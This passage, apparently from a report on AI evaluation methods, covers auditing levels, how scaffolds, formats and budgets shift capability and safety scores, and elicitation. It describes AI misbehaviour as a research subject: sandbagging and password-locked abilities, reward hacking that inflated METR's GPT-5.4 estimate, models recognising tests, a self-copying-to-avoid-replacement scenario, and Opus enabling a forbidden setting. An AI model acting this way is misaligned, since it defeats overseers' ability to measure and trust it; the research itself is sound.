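There is no such ranking for what a model tends to do. A web browser might make a model more likely to leak a confidential file, because it has somewhere to post it, or less likely, because it can look up the company's rules. A model without safeguards may behave worse than the product or just differently, and a tester can't know in advance which setting is the worst case.

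Suppose a bank wants to know whether a cashier could open the safe. It can give the cashier tools and a weekend to try, and if the safe is still shut on Monday, the bank has some evidence that the cashier can't open it. But this test wouldn't show whether the cashier would steal, because the bank told the cashier to open the safe.

Hubinger makes the same point about fine-tuning. Training a model on the dangerous task can counter sandbagging, but the test then no longer shows what the model would have done by default. The tests Hubinger trusts most for measuring capability are therefore of little use for measuring propensity.

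A tester could try to build a safety margin for propensity by making the test more tempting than real life. For example, if a model leaves a million unguarded dollars alone, perhaps it can be trusted with an expense account. But a more extreme temptation also makes the scenario look more like a test, and the model may be behaving well only because it has recognized that it is being tested.

A developer also can't infer a model's propensities from its abilities. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) compared eight models that operate a phone for the user. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.0% on ordinary tasks and MobileAgent 3.5 scored 52.8%. In risky moments where the model took some relevant action, Opus chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%. Across all eight models, the correlation between general ability and safe choices was 0.239. Eight models are too few to estimate a correlation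 precisely, but the gap between Opus and MobileAgent is hard to explain by ability.

### Let auditors see what the public can't

In all of these approaches, outsiders mostly have to trust the developer's account of what it did. As a partial remedy, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer could show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the model report.

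Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check much more than this. They argue that outsiders can't learn enough from publication alone, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Public reports also rarely give a test's precise conditions, or enough information to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. In an audit, outside experts with secure access to confidential information would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards.

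They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors still have to assume | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, with access to several versions of one system and a little internal information | The company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews and the ability to remove safeguards | The parts they sampled are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
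| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or compromised the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year |

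An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This would not rule out abilities that take sophisticated elicitation to find. AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the system they examine is the one customers get. They could catch sloppy testing or a company that published only its best results, but not a secret training run.

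AAL-3 auditors track the company's use of computing power, so they should notice most large undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 audits should work even if the company is trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that countries such as the United States and China might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety.

In January 2026, they judged that only AAL-1 was possible straight away. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought the two highest levels might become possible in 2027 with enough investment. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR's reliance on unverified assurances from OpenAI shows why the difference between these two levels matters.

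Brundage and colleagues also propose that each audit finding state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people access the model, and expire when any of them changes. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. But AI companies change their products far more often, and nobody has agreed on how large a change should cancel a finding.

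Auditors may also not be fully independent, since one who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting how much of an auditor's income can come from one client and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. They would also bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs. Banning everyone who owns shares in AI companies could leave too few auditors, because many of the best-qualified people do.

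Audits are best for checking facts that someone in the company could know, such as whether the test machines were offline. Auditors could also improve the tests. But if nobody knows whether a model must be able to solve a set of puzzles before it can hack into a bank, auditors can't learn the answer from the company's records.

### Why people can read the same result differently

The most sceptical view is that evaluations can't settle these questions, because interpreting the results requires a theory of how models work, and people disagree about that theory. Sceptics make this argument mainly about black-box evaluations, in which testers see only a model's inputs and outputs.

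The first model answers every question in a bioweapons test correctly, but it is only a look-up table of those exact questions and their answers. It can't answer any other question, so its perfect score doesn't show that it could help build a weapon.

The second fails every test question because one of its components recognises these questions and sends them to a weaker sub-model. It uses its full ability on all other questions, so its score of zero doesn't show that it is harmless.

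The sceptics agree that no current model works like this, but they point out that the test results don't rule out either model. People reject both because of beliefs about how training shapes a model, which they rarely write down. Past experience with other tests doesn't fully solve the problem, because if a model trained on one set of questions does well on a second, someone still has to assume that it will do well on a third.

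A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose two researchers both think there is a 50% chance that a model can help build a bioweapon. The first thinks that a model with this ability would almost certainly show it in a test, and gives only a 1% chance that the model has the ability and is hiding it. The second gives that possibility 30%. The model then fails the test, which rules out the case where it has the ability and shows it. The chance that it has the ability is now:

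- First researcher: 1 / (50 + 1) ≈ 2%
- Second researcher: 30 / (50 + 30) = 37.5%

They agreed before the test and disagree after it, although they saw the same result, and repeating the test wouldn't help.

The look-up table is the less worrying of the two imaginary models, because testers can expose it by writing new questions after the developer has finished the model. The table can't contain answers to questions that didn't exist when it was made. The second model is harder to catch because it may detect that the new questions are also a test. The sceptical argument is therefore much stronger against low scores on dangerous tasks and good behaviour in alignment tests than against high scores.

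Fine-tuning narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it. Hubinger thinks a model trained on good answers to questions like those in the test can hide its ability only by interfering with its own training, and expected this to be very difficult until models are well beyond human level. Redwood Research is more worried about ordinary failures. For example, a model might do a task best in a way no human would, and do worse after training on human examples. If a model failed the test even after fine-tuning, Hubinger would probably be more reassured than Redwood Research.

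One reply is that strict guarantees were never a realistic goal. A contributor to the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* thought that claims from evaluations are achievable only with the right qualifications and hedging. For example, a tester might claim that an ability is probably below a stated threshold. People treat most scientific evidence this way. It is a good answer when researchers start with fairly similar beliefs, but it helps less when one puts the chance of hidden ability at 1% and another at 30%, because they will also disagree about the word "probably".

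For alignment, Hubinger preferred to look inside the model and test how well people understand it, but in 2023 nobody knew how to do this reliably. Like Barnett and Thiergart, the sceptics want people to state their assumptions, but they also think researchers will need better theory before they can agree on which ones are true.

### Four questions that divide these views

People who hold these views often agree about what is wrong with current evaluations. Much of their disagreement about how to fix them concerns four questions.

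- How large are the effects of the setting? If a new scaffold or a different group of users changes a score by one or two points, a short description of the test may be enough. If it changes the score by 30 points, there is a much stronger case for testing each configuration separately.
- Can anyone predict these effects, or at least put a limit on them? A safety margin needs a limit. Without one, a developer could leave a margin of 20 points and still be wrong.
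- How much do developers disclose now? If model reports already describe most of the test conditions, a reporting standard would add little. If developers leave out details because they are confidential, auditors could get further than a template. If developers just don't bother to include them, a template might be enough.
- Does writing assumptions down change what developers do? Barnett and Thiergart would attach a halt to inadequate justifications, while STREAM relies on readers to put pressure on the company. If a developer would release the model on the same day with the same safeguards either way, the list of assumptions has made the report longer without making anyone safer.

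## How tools, scaffolds and question format change results

Changing the software around a model can shift its score by less than one point or by more than 60. Researchers have often predicted these shifts incorrectly, so it is hard to set a safety margin without running the tests.

### Adding tools to a hacking test

In April 2024, researchers at Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a set of hacking tests for language models (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). They generated small programs with deliberate security flaws and asked each model for an input that would trigger the flaw. The model had to reply with the input alone, without writing out its reasoning or running the program. None of the models did very well, and the researchers concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

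Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, reran two groups of these tests with a scaffold called Naptime. The models could now reason at length, browse the code, run scripts, inspect the program as it ran, and have their answers checked automatically. In one group, the top score rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00.

Naptime also allowed repeated attempts, but Glazunov and Brand reported enough detail to separate the two effects. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores on that group of tests:

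| Set-up | One attempt | Best of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, rerun | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Most of the gain came from the scaffold and its tools. In the other group, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but the tools account for less of the increase. With one attempt and the same crash detector, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 without Naptime and 0.36 with it. Some of the test programs also had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score of 0.76 fell to 0.55.

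The wording of the task mattered too. Meta didn't mention in its prompt that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, the best-of-20 score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

They did not conclude that the models of 2024 were dangerous. Every test program was short and contained a flaw, whereas a real security researcher has to work out where to look in a huge program that may have none. Meta's practical conclusion may therefore have been right at the time, but its low scores were poor evidence for it, because an attacker would let the model reason and use tools.

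### The same models in three scaffolds

Developers now routinely build agents with tools, but the choice of scaffold still matters. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models, each in three scaffolds, on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, it plays a planner, a worker and a reviewer. In the third, it writes a full plan and then carries it out.

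On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, compared with a gap of 6 points for GPT-5.5. Before collecting any data, Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds.

The 28-point gap leaves out runs that a software bug spoiled, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. Part of the gap may also come from the tools rather than the scaffold, because ReAct, where Opus did worst, had no text editor and used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds.

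A new scaffold can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree across scaffolds, where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, where they carry out tasks on websites. The lower figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.004 to 0.577. Still, a company that picks a model from a leaderboard for a benchmark like OnlineMind2Web may be choosing it mostly because of the scaffold it was tested with.

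The paper recommends testing several scaffolds if the claim is about the model. If the claim is about a finished product, testers should include the product's scaffold in what they measure. For a claim that a model can't do something, the relevant score is the best one across all the scaffolds tested, since attackers can choose their own.

### Safety scores in three scaffolds

Scaffolds also affect safety scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks and analysed 60,112 scored answers. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and analysis plan before the data came in.

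The benchmarks cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refusing the right requests (XSTest and OR-Bench, combined), and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The models answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds:

- **ReAct:** the model could reason over several rounds, with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first could revise it once.
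- **Map-reduce:** the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each separately and then combined the answers.

Across the four benchmarks, the models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% in the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% in map-reduce. Gringras decided beforehand to treat differences of up to 2 points as negligible, and ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold stayed within that limit. Map-reduce lowered the safe-answer rate by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

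"Safe" means something different on each benchmark, so the average combines different measures. On TruthfulQA, where a safe answer is a true one, map-reduce lowered the score from 83.5% to 64.2%, although Gringras had predicted that scaffolds would make no difference there. On the refusal benchmark, map-reduce raised the score by 8.4 points.

The multi-agent scaffold also had a large effect on one type of BBQ question, though its average effect was small. In some BBQ questions the passage gives the answer, and in others it doesn't, so the right answer is "unknown". With a critic, accuracy on questions with a stated answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while accuracy on the others rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%. In a follow-up, Gringras found that strict instructions to check for bias made models answer "unknown" more often even when the passage gave the answer. A company that added such a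 critic to make its product fairer might also make it worse at answering questions when the answer is in the text.

### How map-reduce drops the answer options

Suppose a passage mentions a grandfather and his grandson outside a phone shop. The question is which of them dislikes technology, and the options are the grandfather, the grandson and "not enough information". Map-reduce might handle it like this:

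1. The model receives the whole question with its options and writes sub-questions, such as "Which age groups tend to dislike technology?"
2. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, each answer one sub-question. They don't receive the original question or its options. One worker answers that older people are more likely to dislike technology.
3. A final call receives the workers' answers along with the original question and options. It picks the grandfather, although the passage never says so.

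Gringras checked what text reached each call in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in the input to the first step in 75 runs. They appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of the 148 to the second and 5 of the 125 to the third.

Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt and tested five models on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 in ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, so it regained 29 of the 32 it had lost. DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2 regained almost two thirds of their losses and GPT-5.2 regained 40%, but Llama 4 regained none. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, which may account for some of the recovery. The missing options probably explain much of the loss for most of these models, but not for Llama 4.

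A company that ran multiple-choice questions through this scaffold would get worse answers. But people rarely give a chatbot a list of options, so the 7.3 points don't measure what happens when a scaffold splits up ordinary requests.

The same fault could affect other text, though. If a user asks for a summary of some medical records and adds "leave out the patients' names", a worker that receives only "Summarize record 14" won't have that instruction. Gringras recommends that auditors check which safety instructions reach each worker, and a developer can do this by reading its own logs.

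A scaffold's name doesn't show whether it has this problem. In a small test, the same model on the same 50 questions lost 4 points with a map-reduce scaffold built with the software library LangChain and 28 points with Gringras's own version. In the LangChain version, the workers saw the original question.

### Opposite changes behind one average

On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce appeared to do almost nothing. The share of answers that resisted the user's opinion went from 33.8% to 34.2%. The individual models changed much more:

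| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |

A developer that relied on the average would expect no change from either Opus or Llama. Asked directly, Opus resisted users more than four times as often as Llama, but in map-reduce the two were almost level. (The table has no row for Gemini 3 Pro because the provider had answered those questions with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gringras excluded the results.)

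One possible explanation is that some sub-questions repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions, which gave the workers something to agree with. About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions did this, and with those sets it resisted the user only 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% with the others. But DeepSeek's sub-questions repeated such details even more often, and its score fell by only 4.2 points. Gringras found this pattern after the fact and doesn't claim it is causal.

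Gringras also calculated that the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in all the answers, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. A developer still needs to know how a scaffold will affect its own model, because the 0.5% measures an average effect, in which Llama's gain cancels out Opus's loss.

### Multiple choice and open answers

Map-reduce turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones partway through, so Gringras tested the effect of format separately. Five models answered 220 questions both with and without the answer options.

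| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisted the user) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The gaps range from about 5 to 20 points. The models looked safer but less knowledgeable without multiple-choice options. Their ranking also changed. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% with multiple choice, but Opus beat GPT-5.2 by 75.0% to 60.0% with open answers.

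The main weakness of this comparison is that Gringras scored the two forms differently, using a program to read the chosen option in the multiple-choice form and an AI judge to grade the written answers in the open-ended form. If the judge was lenient, some of the extra safety isn't real. Gringras had an AI model audit 30 of the open-ended answers about bias, and it found no lenient grades, but the audit was small and wasn't done by a human. The difference of 5 to 20 points therefore includes any effect of the scoring as well as the format.

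The Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures, avoids this problem because both of its forms list answer options. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a form with one correct option per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. A reader could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder form in which the model has to identify every correct option. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that when SecureBio tested the two models this way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The two models scored the same on the easier form.

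Questions with one correct option are easier than questions that may have several, partly because they are easier to guess. If one of five options is correct, a random guess is right 20% of the time. If any combination of the five could be correct, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, and a random guess is right about 3% of the time. When only one option is correct, a model can also find it by ruling out the others, without being sure why it is correct.

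SecureBio published the recommended form only after the o3 report, so OpenAI didn't ignore it. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the two pairs of scores aren't perfectly comparable. The choice of form can also mislead readers in the other direction, because the human experts' scores come from the harder form, and a model that took the easier one will look stronger beside them than it should. The same paper notes this flaw in its comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts.

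### How far the safety results reach

Gringras measured what the study calls proxy safety properties, such as bias and sycophancy, but did not test weapons knowledge, hacking or scheming. If bias scores depend on format, scheming scores might too, but these results can't establish the size or direction of that effect.

The scaffolds were also simpler than most commercial ones. ReAct had no web access, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of ReAct runs. ReAct's effect of less than one point is good evidence that a little extra structure does no harm on average, but weak evidence about an agent with a browser, a company email account and a week to work.

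Claude Opus 4.6 wrote much of the testing software for Gringras's study and was also one of the models tested, which is a possible conflict of interest. Small choices in the prompts or in the code that reads the answers could have favoured it. Excluding Opus from the analysis shrinks the map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points, which is still a clear loss, and the tiny effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built by a different model.

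### Do answers about a situation predict what an agent does?

All four of these benchmarks score what a model writes, but many worries about agents concern what they do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers are a poor guide to its actions. They criticise tests in which a model reads a short description of a situation and reports what it would do. In one of their examples, the model reads that it works at an AI company, that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself. It then has to report whether it would make the copy.

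An agent in that situation would receive very different text from the questionnaire. In the paper's mock-up, it gets messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a folder of files and a cheerful email about a new model. No message states that the upgrade means the agent will be replaced, or that it could copy itself. If it decided to copy itself, it could do so in several steps that each look harmless, and change its plan as it went. The scaffold might also give it a memory and prompt it to plan, which could change its decision. Using the questionnaire to predict the agent's behaviour means assuming that none of these differences matter.

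Some models behave worse in agentic tasks than in chat. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models usually refuse harmful requests in chat but often carry out the same requests inside an agent scaffold. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

Some of the other evidence is less relevant. One model's accuracy on questions involving dates was 27.3% with tools, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them. This shows that agents can do more, but a model with more abilities might still make the same choices. Even the chat experiments don't quite test the claim, because a model that refuses a request isn't predicting what it would do as an agent.

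Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open. They accept that a good questionnaire could be valid for risks confined to chat. For agents, they want developers to test them in realistic scenarios that give them real opportunities to misbehave, with precautions against actual harm.

### Real deployments can be as odd as tests

It is less clear what a realistic scenario looks like, because real deployments can be absurd. They can resemble the alignment tests that people often dismiss for putting the model under absurd pressure or having an implausible story. Some programmers leave a coding agent running unattended overnight in a loop that sends it the same prompt until the work is finished. Software bugs have trapped Gemini models in repetitive reasoning, and a model in that state may still be able to use its tools. Gemini 3 once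 generated replies denying that it was 2025 and accusing the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of faking the evidence.

Models have also behaved recklessly during ordinary work. While Anthropic's staff were using Claude Opus 4.6, it switched on a setting whose name warned that anyone who used it for anything but its intended purpose would be fired. If a tester put that name in a scenario, people would probably say it was too silly to be realistic.

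This is a good argument against removing every strange detail from a test. A test with calm instructions, working software and an attentive user leaves out many of the settings where agents run. But the argument doesn't justify every strange test. The overnight loop makes tests with relentless pressure and no supervision more relevant, but not a story in which the model is a secret agent under inspection by the president. The examples also give more reason to expect accidents than to expect a model to pursue hidden goals.

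### What would settle the question

Researchers could directly test whether a model's answers predict its actions. They would describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do, then put the same model into that situation as an agent, using several scaffolds. Suppose ten models all answer that they would never delete a colleague's files, but as agents they delete them in 0% to 40% of runs, depending on the model. The questionnaire would then be useless for choosing among them. If the answers closely tracked the actions across many models and situations, developers could keep using questionnaires, which are much cheaper to run.

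Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also suggest checking a test on models that researchers have trained to misbehave in a known way. If the test can't catch a model trained to sabotage code, a good result for an ordinary model means little. The test should catch such models in various scaffolds and situations. They admit that this check wouldn't cover a model that fakes good behaviour.

Researchers would need to know how common unusual deployments are to decide which ones are worth testing. They could sample real agent set-ups and record the instructions, the tools, and how long each agent runs without supervision. Model developers can supply only part of this information, because other companies build many of the scaffolds.

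For severe risks, the most useful study would repeat Gringras's comparison using tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and deception, and score both question formats the same way. Gringras calls this the highest priority for future work, but left such tests out because they could reveal new methods of attack. Developers that already run these tests privately could publish the range of scores across scaffolds without publishing the methods.

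## How hard the testers tried

A model with the right tools and a good scaffold may still fail a task because the testers stopped too early. A model report can describe most of the testers' effort in a few figures:

- how many attempts the model got at each task, and whether one success in several counted as a pass
- how much each attempt could use, in money, time or tokens (the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes)
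- how many hours people spent improving the prompts and scaffold, and on which tasks
- whether the testers fine-tuned the model, and on how many examples
- whether they used a version that doesn't refuse

The last item needs precise wording. OpenAI first tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability "without production safeguards", but switching off a product's filters doesn't necessarily remove refusals the model learned in training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) would add to the list the rule for stopping an attempt and the uncertainty in the score.

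### Ten failures in ten attempts

If a model has a probability p of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds 5% of the time, testers who give it ten attempts have a 0.95^10 ≈ 60% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes twenty attempts with the same model, tools and prompt has a 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

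Testers can also use the number of failed attempts to calculate how high the true success rate could be. If all ten attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate p is about 26%, the value at which (1 − p)^10 = 0.05. To lower that bound to 1%, the testers would need about 300 attempts without a success.

A low success rate can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, describes calculating the average cost of a success by dividing the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. At $10 an attempt and a 5% success rate, that is $200.

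The assumption that attempts are independent is often false. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If every task had been a coin flip, only about one in 64 would have failed all six runs. Retrying therefore helped on some tasks but was useless on many others, and putting the average success rate into the formula would have overestimated the benefit of retrying. One reason, according to notes on a lecture by the AI researcher Noam Brown in Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, is that repeated samples may contain the same mistake.

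Retrying also requires a target that stays the same. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program on their own computer, from targets that react, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures. Against a target that reacts, the attacker may get only one attempt (k = 1).

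The attacker must also recognise a success. A hacker knows when they have got in, but someone with twenty different answers to a chemistry question may not know which is right. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models and found that this problem limited their gains from parallel attempts.

### What a larger budget buys

Testers limit the budget for each attempt to save money and keep results comparable. In doing so, they assume that a larger budget wouldn't change the result much. For hacking tests, this assumption was fairly safe until late 2025, because models tended to lose track of long tasks or fail to recover from mistakes, so the extra budget was wasted.

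The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular then reran some of their private hacking tests with much larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that models released in November 2025 kept improving at budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

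AISI later used the same kind of data to estimate time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper.

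A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to track progress, because without it the newest models succeed too often to calculate a horizon. The limit is sensible for comparing models, but a developer shouldn't use the resulting scores to claim that a model can't do something.

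Outside hacking, the gains vary a lot. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models more tokens than published tests usually allow. The models could submit many answers in one run, and the run counted as a success if any answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
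|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench is better evidence that extra tokens sometimes don't help, since a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The two large gains are averages over models that differed widely, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

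In half the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The higher figure is more relevant to hacking, where the target computer's response shows whether an attack worked, than to expert advice, where usually nobody can confirm the answer straight away.

Testers can also spend the same number of tokens on one long attempt or several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget for Humanity's Last Exam into ten attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse. So a figure like "10 million tokens per task" doesn't fully describe how hard the testers tried.

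An attacker doesn't need a large budget to get more out of a model than a basic test does. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, tried to improve a freely downloadable model's score on 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high school students. They limited themselves to eight hours on one high-end Nvidia chip, which cost under $36, and used no help from experts or stronger models. The model's success rate rose from 58% to above 80%. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because the 58% is for a single attempt and the best results allowed several. But real attackers can also make several attempts at any target that doesn't react.

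### Cases where more effort changed little

Expensive scaffolds and bigger budgets don't always raise the score. METR (2026) checked whether its simple scaffolds were holding models back by comparing them with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. METR resampled its results many times, and with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, which is about a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

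METR then raised the budget for Opus in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. The 8 million may already have been enough for these tasks, since it is more than three times the limit AISI uses for tracking.

The commercial scaffolds may have done poorly because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 sometimes finished a run in Codex by offering to do more for a user who didn't exist. METR also admits that its connections to the two products were rough and that better prompting might have improved the results moderately.

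AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, as in code, hacking and mathematics. METR's result is an exception, because its tasks are mostly software, which a model can check by running the code. For now, testers have to try a larger budget to find out whether it changes the result.

### OpenAI's advice to outside testers

In May 2026, OpenAI published guidance for the outside groups that test its models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks them to state which kind of claim they are making, because each needs a different set-up:

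- To claim that a model can or can't do something, testers should use the strongest set-up that a capable user might reasonably build.
- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and choose the scaffolds in advance.
- To claim that safeguards work, they should make the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could make.

OpenAI wants testers to call a score a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget they can manage. It cites an AISI test in which going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. It also wants reports to list the turns, tokens, attempts, time and money used, and the expected cost per success where that applies.

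The guidance names five things that can distort a score. Reward hacking (getting credit through a shortcut) and contamination (having seen the answers before or being able to look them up) make a model look more capable than it is. Refusals and sandbagging make it look less capable. Broken problems usually lower the score, for example when a file is missing, but they can raise it if the answers were left where the model could find them.

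These corrections can be large. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when human reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking. More effort from the testers would not have fixed the overestimate.

OpenAI has an interest in how other people test its products, but most of this advice would make its models look more dangerous. Its recommendation that testers run at least a baseline in Codex is open to question, because METR's comparison gives little reason to think that Codex improves a model's performance more than a simple scaffold does, at least for GPT-5. The guidance doesn't cover propensity claims, because OpenAI thinks researchers need to learn more about how scaffolds affect them.

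There is little evidence that current models sandbag on their own initiative. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release, and the model still answered correctly. However, in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples, so it may have answered honestly because it noticed the test. According to a summary titled *Sandbagging*, Anthropic instead had another Claude model check 1,000 test transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview for signs of deliberate failure, 597 of them from a version trained not to refuse.

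Researchers have also built models that sandbag, to see whether testers can catch them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform on certain tests and another tried to identify them. The researchers judged that the models of the time probably could not get past basic monitoring, but that judgement is now a year old. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained models to show an ability only when given a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best, which is a reason to include it in tests for dangerous abilities even if nobody suspects the model of hiding anything.

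### Why an inability claim needs an expiry date

A claim that a model cannot do something can become false without any change to the model. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have found hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved a model as much as increasing its training compute by a factor of 5 to 20 would have.

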